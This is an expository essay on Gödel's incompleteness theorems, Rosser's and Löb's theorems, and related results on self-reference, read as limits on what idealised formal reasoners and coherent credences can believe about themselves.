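# Gödel's limits on what formal reasoners can believe, and the agent that defies every belief about it

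## Formal reasoners, provability and degrees of belief

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems, which concern what a system of fixed axioms and rules can prove. They also apply to belief. A reasoner that believes exactly what such a system proves cannot believe anything the system cannot prove, including some statements about the reasoner itself. A related difficulty affects reasoners that hold beliefs by degrees.

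Suppose you have to write down, as a percentage, how likely Ana is to leave a building by the left-hand door, and she reads your note before she leaves. If you give the left-hand door 50 per cent or more, she goes right; otherwise she goes left. A bystander who has seen the note can predict her perfectly, yet no number you write will favour the door she takes. To decide whether you have made a mistake or whether even an ideally rational forecaster could do no better, we need exact accounts of what a reasoner is, what it means for a reasoner to believe something, and how a statement can depend on someone's beliefs about it.

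### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that generate further statements, called theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A program can therefore check proofs. It can also list the theorems by going through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, testing whether each is a proof, and printing the last line of each one that is. Every theorem eventually appears on the list.

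Listing is weaker than deciding. Someone who watches the list for a particular statement will eventually see it if it is a theorem, but otherwise she will wait forever without ever having grounds to stop. Logicians call a set decidable only when some procedure can always determine whether a given item belongs to it.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, prefers the word "honest", and illustrates the difference with a head of state who denies that his reactor is on fire. His story is false from the start, but he contradicts himself only when he confesses. A formal system can also be consistent but unsound. Suppose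 a system's only axiom about numbers is that every number equals zero. The system never contradicts itself, since the axiom would be true in a world with a single number, but it is unsound as an account of the ordinary natural numbers.

The standard formal system for those numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. An answer on AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers take questions from the public, lists seven modest assumptions that make up most of it:

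- x + 1 is never 0.
- If x + 1 = y + 1, then x = y.
- x + 0 = x.
- x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1.
- x · 0 = 0.
- x · (y + 1) = (x · y) + x.
- Every number above 0 is one more than some number.

PA adds induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that a formula of its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still tell whether a given sentence is one of them. Logicians usually take PA to be sound.

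### Reading theorems as beliefs

What follows depends on reading a logician's "the system proves p" as "the reasoner believes p". Smullyan (1987) made this switch openly in *Forever Undecided*, a book of puzzles that leads up to Gödel's theorems. He wrote Bp for the proposition that a reasoner believes p, and pointed out that B could equally stand for something else, such as provability when he came to mathematical systems. An argument that uses only the formal properties of B holds on either reading.

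A formal reasoner is one whose beliefs are exactly the theorems of a formal system. It is consistent if it never believes both a statement and its negation, and sound if it believes only truths. *Languages with Self Reference II*, a paper on formal theories of belief, distinguishes theorems that are an agent's own conclusions, including some about its own conclusions, from theorems that are the conclusions of someone else reasoning about that agent. The distinction matters because the bystander who watches Ana can easily answer a question that you cannot.

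Formal reasoners are idealised, and no person is one. Smullyan's simplest reasoner believes every tautology (a statement true by its logical form alone) and believes q whenever it believes both p and "if p then q". Because there are infinitely many tautologies, Smullyan conceded that believing them all requires "something like immortality". "Believes" therefore has to mean "will believe sooner or later", with no limit on time or memory.

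Under the other half of his definition, the reasoner accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts, so its beliefs are closed under deduction. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, opens with two chess-playing programs that take this assumption too literally. One asks whether the other knows the rules of chess, and it does. Because chess is a finite game, the rules settle whether White can force a win, so the programs conclude that they must already know the answer and have no reason to play. In fact, no foreseeable computer could carry out the search needed to find it. The programs are relying on a false model of belief, which a formal reasoner satisfies by definition.

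Formal reasoners also differ from people in that they never revise their premises. In this framework, a reasoner that drops an axiom becomes a different reasoner. In one of Smullyan's puzzles, a visitor who believes certain rules about an island reasons himself into a contradiction. Smullyan remarked that such a visitor would have rational grounds for doubting the rules, but stipulated that he continues to believe them.

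These idealisations matter less when the result is a limit on what a reasoner can believe. If a tireless reasoner never comes to believe some statement, then a slower one with the same axioms and rules, which gives up after a million steps, never comes to believe it either. The idealisations matter more when the result is that a reasoner will come to believe something. A tireless reasoner with contradictory premises will certainly reach the contradiction, while a person might hold the same premises for years without noticing it.

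### How arithmetic can be about proofs and programs

PA's sentences are about numbers, so it is not obvious how a reasoner that believes only theorems of PA could have beliefs about beliefs. Gödel's solution was to code sentences as numbers. The scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* assigns a number to each symbol: 1 to "0", 2 to the successor mark ′ (which means "plus one"), 5 to "=", and so on. It then turns a string of symbols into a single number by using the symbol numbers as exponents on the successive primes 2, 3, 5, 7. The sentence "0 = 0" has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, and its code is

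2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so the process can be reversed. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², and the exponents 1 and 2 are the symbol numbers for the expression 0′, PA's name for the number one. Any other scheme works if a program can translate in both directions.

A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a code number too. Whether a sequence proves a formula is therefore a relation between two numbers, which PA expresses with the formula Prf(x, y). This formula is true when x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y, and a program can check it for any given x and y. The provability predicate Prov(y) is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". If ⌜p⌝ stands for the code number of p, then Prov(⌜p⌝) is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the system proves p. On the belief reading, this means that the reasoner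 believes p.

The same kind of coding covers computation. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) state, even a simple arithmetical language contains a formula that is true of a number k exactly when the kth Turing machine (a program, in the standard idealised model of a computer) halts on input k. Proofs in this area lean again and again on one fact about such formulas:

**If a program halts, PA proves that it halts.**

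A program that halts does so after a finite number of steps. As Oberhoff explains, writing out those steps inside the formal system, up to the one where the program stops, gives a proof that it halts. The proof may be extremely long, but a formal reasoner has no limit on the length of its proofs.

There is no such guarantee for a program that runs for ever. PA can prove that the program is still running after any particular number of steps by writing out the run that far, but no finite stretch of the run proves that it never halts.

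If a formal reasoner's system includes PA, then whenever it believes p, it also believes that it believes p. Suppose a program searches for a proof of p and halts when it finds one. If the reasoner believes p, a proof exists, so the search halts and PA proves that it halts. The reasoner therefore proves Prov(⌜p⌝), the statement that it believes p. If the reasoner does not believe p, the search never halts, so the argument does not apply.

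### A sentence about itself

Codes let arithmetic refer to sentences, but a sentence that refers to itself needs one more device, because PA has no word like "this". The MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Self-reference* build the device up from ordinary English. They start with the philosopher W. V. Quine's trick of attaching a phrase to its own quotation, then move to substitution, which carries over to formal languages.

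Here is a harmless example. Take a phrase that contains the letter x, and replace the x with the whole phrase in quotation marks. Call the result the self-insertion of the phrase. The self-insertion of "x has fewer than ten words" is the sentence

"x has fewer than ten words" has fewer than ten words,

which happens to be true. Now apply the same operation to a phrase that itself mentions self-insertion: "the self-insertion of x has fewer than twenty words". The result is

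The self-insertion of "the self-insertion of x has fewer than twenty words" has fewer than twenty words.

We can call this sentence D. It ascribes a property to the self-insertion of the quoted phrase, which is D itself. So D is true exactly when it has fewer than twenty words, and it is true because it has seventeen. Replacing "twenty" with "ten" in both places would make the sentence false, since it would still have seventeen words.

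The diagonal lemma is this construction with code numbers in place of quotations. Let A(x) be any formula with one free variable, a gap where a number can go. Substituting a number into a formula is a mechanical operation, so PA has a formula S(x, n, y) for it, which is true when y is the code of the sentence that results from putting the number n into the gap of the formula with code x. The proof, as Raatikainen (2015), in *The Diagonalization Lemma*, sets it out, takes four steps:

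1. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that A(y) and S(x, x, y)". It plays the part of "the self-insertion of x has property A".
2. B(x) has a code number. Call it k.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k), which comes from putting B's own code number into B.
4. PA can carry out the substitution, so it proves that the only y for which S(k, k, y) holds is the code of B(k), which is ⌜D⌝. The sentence D therefore reduces to A(⌜D⌝), and PA proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

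For any property that the language can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. *Diagonal lemma*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, compares the lemma to quining, which means writing programs that produce their own source code.

The lemma establishes only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, and that PA can prove this. The proofs that use the lemma need only this equivalence. People often describe D as a sentence that says of itself that it has property A, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on that description, because the lemma does not make D and A(⌜D⌝) the same sentence or give them the same meaning.

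### Degrees of belief

A formal reasoner can believe a statement, believe its negation, or believe neither. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent reasoner with enough arithmetic always leaves some statements undecided. Credences allow finer distinctions among these statements. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty that the statement is true and 0 is certainty that it is false.

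Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability and give logically equivalent sentences the same value. Logical truths get credence 1, and when two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. The credences in p and in its negation therefore add up to 1.

Coherence brings back closure under deduction. Suppose a coherent reasoner has credence 1 in p and credence 1 in "if p then q". If q is false, at least one of those statements is false too, and the reasoner gives credence 0 to each being false. So it has credence 1 in q. A coherent reasoner who is certain of PA's axioms is therefore certain of everything PA proves, and one who is certain of the rules of chess is already certain either that White can force a win or that White can't. The definition also doesn't require that a program be able to calculate the credences,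 and in that respect a coherent reasoner may be even further from a real one than a formal reasoner is.

Coherence governs credences at a single time. The usual rule for changing them is conditioning: on learning E, and nothing more, the reasoner's new credence in a statement H is its old credence in "H and E" divided by its old credence in E. (If the old credence in E was 0, the rule gives no answer.) For an example, take Ana's colleague Ben, who uses the same two doors and never reads forecasts. He tends to go left when the light over the left-hand door is on. A forecaster who has not yet looked at the light starts with these credences:

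| | Ben goes left | Ben goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Light off | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The four entries add up to 1. The credence that Ben goes left is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, and the credence that the light is on is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. If the forecaster sees that the light is on, the credence that Ben goes left rises to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If the light is off, it falls to 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

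Introspection is certainty about one's own credences. Before looking at the light, an introspective forecaster has credence 1 in the statement "my credence that Ben goes left is 0.60" and credence 0 in the same statement with 0.70. People are seldom like this, and many would struggle to put any number on Ben at all. Introspection makes no difference to predicting Ben, because his choice does not depend on the forecaster's credence. Ana's choice depends only on that number, so a forecaster who knows her habit and the number on the note can work out which door she will take. The same difficulty can arise without a person who reads notes. If a language has a formula for "the reasoner's credence in a given sentence is below 1/2", the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in it is below 1/2.

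## The sentence a consistent reasoner cannot settle

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that, for at least one statement, a consistent formal reasoner whose beliefs include PA never comes to believe either the statement or its negation. Gödel proved the theorem with a sentence about numbers. Oberhoff retells the proof with a sentence about a program, which makes it easier to follow. PA can express that sentence because it can describe what programs do.

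### Alice and Bob

Alice is a program that lists the theorems of a formal system that includes PA. Her list contains everything she believes. Bob is a program that runs Alice and reads each line of her list as it appears. If the line "Bob never halts" appears, he halts. Otherwise he keeps reading.

Bob's instructions mention Bob, which may look circular. Oberhoff avoids the circularity with a program P that takes another program's code as input. Given the code of a program A, P searches for a proof that A never halts on its own code, and halts if it finds one. Bob is P running on P's own code. He therefore searches for a proof that P never halts on its own code, which is equivalent to "Bob never halts". This is the same self-insertion trick as before, applied to programs instead of sentences.

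Suppose Alice proves "Bob never halts". That line is somewhere on her list, so Bob reaches it after finitely many steps and halts. Whenever a program halts, PA proves that it halts, so Alice also proves "Bob halts". She now believes a statement and its negation. So if Alice is consistent, she never proves "Bob never halts".

Only one line can make Bob halt, and a consistent Alice never prints it, so he runs for ever. "Bob never halts" is therefore true, but Alice doesn't believe it. The argument so far has assumed that Alice is consistent and can write out the finite run of a program, but not that her beliefs are true.

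Now suppose Alice proves "Bob halts". If she is consistent, Bob never halts, so this belief is false. If she is sound, she has no false beliefs, so she proves neither "Bob halts" nor "Bob never halts". The sentence "Bob never halts" is true exactly when Alice does not prove it, so it plays the same role as Gödel's own sentence, often paraphrased as "This sentence is not provable".

The first theorem also requires a theory to include enough arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the seven basic assumptions of PA are enough, without induction, but that the theorem does not apply to some weaker or different theories. A theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication can settle every statement in its language, and so can the standard elementary theory of Euclidean geometry, but neither language is rich enough to describe Bob.

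### A consistent reasoner that is wrong about Bob

The second half of the proof works even if Alice is not sound, as long as she is never wrong when she proves that a program halts. Logicians call this condition 1-consistency. Gödel assumed a slightly stronger condition called ω-consistency. A reasoner violates ω-consistency if it believes that some number has a certain property, but also believes of each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on that it lacks that property.

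A consistent reasoner that believes "Bob halts" can still write out the first n steps of Bob's run, for any number n, and prove that he hasn't halted by then. None of these results contradicts "Bob halts", because that statement doesn't say at which step he stops. The statement is false, but as Oberhoff notes, we can never catch the system in a contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same situation in terms of the structures that PA's axioms are true of. These include the ordinary numbers and also larger structures, called non-standard models, which contain extra elements that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models Bob does halt, at a "step" whose number is one of the extra elements. The belief that Bob halts is true in those models, so it leads to no contradiction even though it is false of the ordinary numbers.

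We can construct such a reasoner. Let Alice believe exactly the theorems of PA, and let Carol have PA's axioms plus one more, "Bob halts", where Bob is still the program that reads Alice's list. If Carol's axioms led to a contradiction, PA would prove "Bob never halts", which it doesn't do if it is consistent. So if PA is consistent, Carol is consistent too, although she is wrong about Bob.

Carol is also wrong about the program that reads her own list, which we can call Carol's Bob. She can reason as follows:

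1. Bob halts, and only one line can make him halt, so PA proves "Bob never halts".
2. Since Bob halts, PA also proves "Bob halts". So PA is inconsistent.
3. My axioms include all of PA's, so I am inconsistent as well, and an inconsistent reasoner proves everything.
4. I will therefore prove "Carol's Bob never halts" at some point, and Carol's Bob will then halt.

Each step follows from the ones before it, but the conclusion is false because the starting point was false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, uses the term "self-hating" for a consistent theory like this that contains the belief that it is inconsistent. Carol has an opinion on the statement she was supposed to be unable to settle, so we need a different program from the original Bob.

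### Rosser's change to the program

In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser found a way to do without the extra assumption. In terms of programs, Rosser's Bob reads Alice's list as the original Bob does, but watches for two lines instead of one. If "Rosser's Bob never halts" appears first, he halts. If "Rosser's Bob halts" appears first, he stops reading and endlessly repeats one instruction that does nothing.

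Assume only that Alice is consistent, and suppose she proves "Rosser's Bob never halts". She never proves that he halts, so Rosser's Bob reaches this line first and halts. PA proves that he halts, so Alice does too, and she contradicts herself.

Suppose instead that she proves "Rosser's Bob halts". Again the opposite line never appears, so he comes to this one first and enters the loop. Alice cannot always prove that a program runs for ever, but here she can write out the finite run up to the loop and then prove that a loop with no exit never ends. So she proves "Rosser's Bob never halts", and again contradicts herself.

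A consistent Alice therefore proves neither statement, and Rosser's Bob reads her list forever without finding either one. The same argument applies to Carol. She may be mistaken about the original Bob and about her own consistency, but she can't settle what Rosser's Bob will do when he reads her list.

The original Bob responds to only one of the two possible beliefs about him, so a reasoner can hold the other belief falsely without any finite run showing the mistake. Whichever belief Alice forms about Rosser's Bob, he does the opposite in a way she can prove.

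Rosser's own sentence was "For every proof of this sentence, there is a shorter disproof." Comparing lengths serves the same purpose here as "appears first" does in the program. Aaronson at first worried that this ordering of proofs would have no natural counterpart in a proof about programs. He found one, then learned from a reader that Kleene's 1967 textbook already had essentially the same argument. Another reader, Amit Sahai, contributed a self-referential program that works like Rosser's Bob.

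With this improvement, the theorem covers every consistent formal reasoner with enough arithmetic. It is also constructive, because a mechanical procedure can take the program that lists a reasoner's beliefs and write down a statement that the reasoner will never settle.

### What an onlooker can see

We have just concluded that Bob never halts. Alice can't reach that conclusion, but she can follow nearly all of the argument. It is ordinary reasoning about programs, and it gives her a proof that if she is consistent, then Bob never halts. She can't prove that she is consistent, which is the subject of Gödel's second theorem.

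An onlooker who has that premise may otherwise know much less than Alice. Suppose Alice's system is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive all of ordinary mathematics. Dan believes only what follows from PA and the axiom "Alice is consistent". He has no beliefs about infinite sets, yet he can prove that Bob never halts, which Alice can't prove. Dan has this advantage because Bob reads Alice's list, not Dan's.

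Dan's conclusion also depends on his extra axiom. If ZFC contained a contradiction, Alice would eventually prove everything, including "Bob never halts", and Bob would halt. Bob runs for ever exactly when Alice is consistent, so Dan has no better reason to believe that Bob runs for ever than to believe that Alice is consistent.

To take away Dan's advantage, we replace Alice's code with Dan's inside Bob. The result, Dan's Bob, halts if and only if Dan proves that Dan's Bob never halts. Everything we proved about Alice now holds for Dan: if he is consistent, Dan's Bob runs for ever and Dan never proves it. A third party who believes that Dan is consistent can see this, and we can then write a Bob for the third party. (Whether it works against a human onlooker depends on whether a program could list that person's beliefs.)

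### Adding the missing axiom

If Alice is missing one true statement, we can give it to her as an axiom. Let Alice₁ have all of Alice's axioms and also "Bob never halts", which she can then prove in one line. The original Bob doesn't react, because he is still reading the original Alice's list, which hasn't changed, so the new axiom is true.

But Alice₁ is a formal reasoner too, with a list of her own. Let Bob₁ be the program that reads that list and halts if it finds "Bob₁ never halts". By the same argument as before, Alice₁ never proves this statement, and it is true. We can add it as well, and carry on:

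| Reasoner | Axioms | A true statement it never proves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | PA | Bob never halts |
| Alice₁ | Alice's axioms and "Bob never halts" | Bob₁ never halts |
| Alice₂ | Alice₁'s axioms and "Bob₁ never halts" | Bob₂ never halts |
| Alice∞ | PA and every statement that this series adds | Bob∞ never halts |

The last row adds all of these axioms at once, which someone might hope would solve the problem. A simple rule generates them, so a program can list them one by one and recognise each as an axiom. Alice∞ is therefore still a formal reasoner, and another program can read her list.

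Removing a needed axiom from a complete theory makes it incomplete, but restoring the axiom makes it complete again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories like PA "essentially incomplete" because every consistent formal system that extends them is also incomplete. Essential incompleteness doesn't make any truth unprovable in an absolute sense, because we can give a new reasoner any statement in the right-hand column as an axiom, and it can then prove that statement in one line. But there is another statement that the new reasoner cannot settle. Taking all true statements of arithmetic as axioms would leave nothing unsettled, but no program can list them all.

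Consistency is not much help in choosing the next axiom. Carol added "Bob halts" where Alice₁ added "Bob never halts", and both are consistent. Discussing Oberhoff's essay on his own blog, Aaronson wrote that settling every question would take infinitely many new axioms, and that no algorithm can choose them infallibly. He pointed out that Gödel's theorem does not stop a fallible procedure from choosing as well as people do.

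### Reasoners that do not draw every conclusion

Unlike real believers, all of these reasoners believe everything that follows from their axioms. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, Parikh (2007) calls it absurd that anyone who knows PA's axioms should thereby know all its theorems.

People do draw some conclusions automatically. For example, Kaplan and Schubert (2000) note that someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly also believes that Fido is a dog. They think the inferences a believer makes without effort depend on the mechanism that maintains the beliefs, and they see no reason to expect a simple logical rule to describe those inferences.

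Even if a program doesn't have to print what follows from its statements, it can't print all the truths of arithmetic and nothing false. To prove this, let A be any program that prints statements. Because A is a program, arithmetic can express "A prints the sentence with code y", and the diagonal lemma then gives us a sentence that amounts to "A does not print this statement". If A prints this sentence, A has printed something false. If A doesn't print it, the sentence is true and missing from A's output.

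This proof uses no rules of inference. Aaronson points out in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel* that the theorem requires only that the system never endorse a falsehood and that a computer be able to check what it endorses. He considers a program that accepts or rejects heuristic explanations, such as the statistical reasons for thinking that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. If the program never accepts an explanation of something false, then some true statement has no explanation that the program accepts. The result is weaker for arguments meant only to show plausibility, because a false statement can have a plausible argument. In that case, there is a sentence that is either true and has no acceptable argument for its plausibility, or false because such an argument exists.

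If we assume only that A is consistent, meaning that it never prints both a statement and its negation, we can rule out much less. Suppose Bob halts if and only if A prints "Bob never halts". A can print that line and remain consistent. The line is then false, because Bob halts, but A doesn't have to print "Bob halts" as well. A can even settle every statement by printing exactly those sentences with an even number of "not" signs at the front, counting zero as even. For every sentence, it then prints either that sentence or its negation, and never both, but some of what it prints is false, such as "0 = 1".

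Rosser's theorem rules out such a program when its output is closed under deduction and includes PA. Alice proves every true report of a finite run and would contradict herself if she also believed a false one, so her consistency guarantees that she is right about programs that halt. Without closure, consistency does not guarantee this, but we can require correctness about halting programs directly and check whether the limit still holds.

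It does, as Aaronson shows with what he calls the Consistent Guessing Problem. Some programs answer yes, some answer no, and some run for ever. Given any such program, a guesser must say yes or no, and its guess must match the program's answer if there is one. If the program runs for ever, either guess will do. Suppose a program could do this. Then we could write another program, Q, that runs the guesser on Q itself and gives the opposite answer, much as Ana treats your note. The guesser always replies, so Q always answers, and the guesser is wrong about it. So no program can settle every question of this kind and be right whenever the program in question stops, whatever its other beliefs.

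A program that isn't closed under deduction can correctly assert its own consistency. The forum thread *some thoughts on ai philosophy and safety* discusses a game, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a program A tries to print as many true statements as it can without printing a false one. One statement it might print is Con(A), "for no statement S does A print both S and not-S". A program that prints ten theorems of PA and then Con(A), and stops, has printed only true statements. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent formal reasoner can't prove the corresponding statement about itself. According to the thread, a strong player that prints Con(A) can't go on to print everything that follows from it. Christiano concluded that a good player's statements won't be closed under inference.

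Another participant objected that holding statements back can't exempt a program from Gödel's theorem, because a program can always list another program's output. The participant added that a player who prints only what follows from some formal system may as well print all of it. This is right for any given player. Take a truthful A, and let A⁺ print everything that follows from A's statements. Whatever follows from truths is true, so A⁺ is truthful and prints at least as much as A did. If A printed Con(A), A⁺ prints it too, and it is still true because it is about A. But if the list includes PA, A⁺ can't print Con(A⁺). A program that leaves out some conclusions can therefore print a true statement that its own output is consistent, but it omits truths that another program could print. The game also has no best player, since for every truthful A there is a program that prints all of A's statements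 and also the true sentence that A had to leave out.

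## Why a reasoner cannot vouch for its own beliefs

Alice can prove that if she is consistent, Bob never halts. If she could also prove that she is consistent, she would prove "Bob never halts". Bob would then find that line on her list and halt, and she would have contradicted herself. So a consistent Alice never proves that she is consistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general theorem about beliefs of the form "if I believe p, then p is true". The second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which p is a contradiction. Löb's theorem also determines how far a reasoner can trust itself about any particular statement, and whether it can trust another reasoner with the same axioms.

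### What Alice believes about her own believing

Löb's proof uses three facts about Alice, which logicians call the derivability conditions. Here □p is short for Prov(⌜p⌝), which is how Alice expresses "I believe p", and ⊢ p means "Alice proves p". The conditions hold for all sentences p and q.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | If ⊢ p, then ⊢ □p | If Alice believes p, she believes that she believes p. |
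| Condition 2 | ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | Alice believes that if she believes "if p then q" and also believes p, then she believes q. |
| Condition 3 | ⊢ □p → □□p | Alice believes that if she believes p, then she believes that she believes p. |

Condition 1 holds because a search for a proof of p halts if there is one, and PA proves that it halts. Condition 2 holds because we can turn a proof of "if p then q" and a proof of p into a proof of q by writing one after the other and adding q as the last line. This is a simple operation on code numbers, and PA can prove that it always works.

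Condition 3 resembles condition 1 but requires more of Alice. Condition 1 is a fact we worked out about her from outside, and it concerns only statements she believes. To satisfy condition 3, she has to follow our argument herself and accept its conclusion for every p, including statements she never comes to believe. Writing that argument out in arithmetic is laborious, but PA's induction axioms are strong enough for it. In Smullyan's terms, a reasoner is of type 4 if she meets all three conditions and believes every tautology and whatever follows from her beliefs.

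### Löb's theorem

**If Alice believes □p → p, then she believes p.**

Nobody has proved or refuted the statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose Alice believes "if I ever come to believe that there are infinitely many such pairs, then there are". By Löb's theorem, she must then also believe that there are infinitely many such pairs, even though her first belief seems only to express trust in her own judgment, without taking a side on the question.

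For the proof, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence C that is equivalent to "if Alice believes C, then p".

| Line | Alice proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □p → p | Assumption |
| 2 | C ↔ (□C → p) | Diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(C → (□C → p)) | Condition 1, from one half of line 2 |
| 4 | □C → □(□C → p) | Condition 2, from line 3 |
| 5 | □C → (□□C → □p) | Condition 2 again, from line 4 |
| 6 | □C → □□C | Condition 3 |
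| 7 | □C → □p | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □C → p | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | C | Lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | □C | Condition 1, from line 9 |
| 11 | p | Lines 8 and 10 |

In lines 2 to 7, Alice proves, without assuming that she is reliable, that believing C would lead her to believe p. At line 8 she uses her trust in herself to go from "I would believe p" to p, which gives her "if I believe C, then p". That statement is equivalent to C, so she has proved C. She therefore believes C, and p follows.

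Another program, Eve, illustrates the theorem. Bob halts only if Alice believes that he won't, whereas Eve reads Alice's list and halts if she finds the line "Eve halts". If the line never appears, she runs for ever. Both outcomes look coherent, but Alice can see from Eve's instructions that if "Eve halts" is on the list, Eve halts. This is □p → p, with "Eve halts" as p, so by the theorem Alice proves "Eve halts", and Eve does halt.

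Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, traces Löb's theorem to a question the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability, which are the counterparts of Eve in arithmetic. He also describes an application to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this application, a program reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When the program plays a copy of itself, a proof that the copy cooperates would make the copy cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. Ahrenbach notes that Critch (2016) adapted the theorem to proofs of limited length, which a real program would need.

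### A reasoner who believes she is consistent

Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as "0 = 1". Then "I am consistent" is ¬□⊥. Since ⊥ is false, ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which has the form □p → p. If Alice believes she is consistent, then by Löb's theorem she believes ⊥. This proves the second incompleteness theorem again, without using Bob.

Smullyan gave the same result as a story. On a certain island, knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones, and every native is one or the other. A native says to a visitor, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." The visitor is a reasoner of type 4 who believes the rules of the island and also believes that she is consistent. She reasons as follows:

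1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. I will then believe what he said, which is that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. But I will also believe that I do believe it, since I always know what I believe. So I will be inconsistent.
3. I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
4. That is exactly what he said, so he told the truth, and he is a knight.

At step 4 she believes that he is a knight, so steps 1 and 2 are now true of her, and her belief that she is consistent has made her inconsistent. The visitor could give up the rules of the island, but Alice has no such premise to drop, because her version of the native's remark comes from the diagonal lemma.

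None of this is a reason to suspect that Alice is inconsistent. An inconsistent reasoner believes everything, including that she is consistent, so even if Alice believed in her own consistency, that would not be evidence for it.

### Four beliefs about oneself

People often run together several kinds of self-trust that come out differently under these theorems. Suppose that Alice is consistent.

| Alice's belief | In symbols | Can she hold it? |
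|---|---|---|
| "I believe p" | □p | Yes, whenever she believes p |
| "I am consistent" | ¬□⊥ | No |
| "If I believe p, then p", for one p | □p → p | Only if she already believes p |
| "If I believe p, then p", for every p | □p → p for all p | No |

Alice can recognise each of her beliefs once she has it, but if she is consistent, she never believes that there is something she doesn't believe. An inconsistent reasoner believes every statement, and Alice can prove this about herself. So if she believed "I don't believe this" about any statement, she could infer that she is consistent, which a consistent Alice can't do.

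In the third row, believing p makes the conditional "if I believe p, then p" trivial, since it follows from p alone. Löb's theorem rules out every other case. Ahrenbach reports that Smullyan uses the word "modest" for reasoners like this, who are confident only of the particular beliefs for which they have proofs.

The last row fails because p can be ⊥. Smullyan showed that an apparently weaker claim also fails. Suppose Alice believes, for every p, that if she believes that she believes p, then she believes p. One instance is □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, with □⊥ in the place of p, she believes □⊥, which means that she believes she is inconsistent. That belief is false, and so is □□⊥ → □⊥, because she believes that she believes ⊥ but does not believe ⊥.

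Believing that a reasoner is consistent is also much weaker than trusting what it proves, even when the reasoner is somebody else. Suppose Dan's axioms are PA and "Alice is consistent". He still can't prove "if Alice believes that Bob halts, then Bob halts". Dan knows that Bob never halts, so for him this statement amounts to "Alice doesn't believe that Bob halts". If she doesn't, then adding "Bob never halts" to her axioms creates no contradiction, and everything Dan believes follows from the enlarged set. So if Dan could prove the statement, he could also prove his own consistency.

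### When "knows" applies to sentences

Prov is a formula of arithmetic, and we worked out its properties from Alice's program. Philosophers who study knowledge often go about it the other way. They introduce a new predicate K, read K(⌜p⌝) as "Alice knows p", and lay down rules that knowledge ought to obey. The philosopher Richard Montague showed in 1963 that two very natural rules are already too many:

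- K(⌜p⌝) → p, for every p. What Alice knows is true.
- If the theory proves p, it also proves K(⌜p⌝). Alice knows whatever the theory proves.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N equivalent to ¬K(⌜N⌝), or "Alice doesn't know this sentence". If she knows N, then N is true by the first rule, so she doesn't know it. The theory therefore proves that she doesn't know N. Since this is equivalent to N, the theory also proves N, and by the second rule it proves that she knows N, which contradicts what it proved before.

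The argument doesn't depend on Alice's powers of inference or introspection. Prov avoids the paradox because it obeys only the second rule. PA proves Prov(⌜p⌝) → p only when it also proves p.

Beliefs can be false, so a belief predicate doesn't have to satisfy the first rule. But Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that dropping the rule doesn't help if the believer accepts it about herself. He assumed that she believes the theorems of arithmetic, that her beliefs satisfy conditions 2 and 3, and that she believes "if I believe p, then p" for every p. By the steps of Löb's proof, it follows that she believes every sentence. Her beliefs are then inconsistent, even if the theory that describes her is consistent.

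After Montague, many researchers treated "knows" as an operator, a word like "not" that attaches directly to a sentence. A predicate attaches to a name of the sentence, such as its code number. The diagonal lemma works by manipulating those names, so it doesn't apply to a language without them. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, argues that Montague's result needlessly diverted the field. He holds that operators are no safer than predicates once the language allows self-reference, and that consistent treatments with predicates are possible, especially for belief and knowledge. *Languages with Self Reference II* supports the first point by showing that operators lose their apparent advantage when self-reference and substitution are added to their languages.

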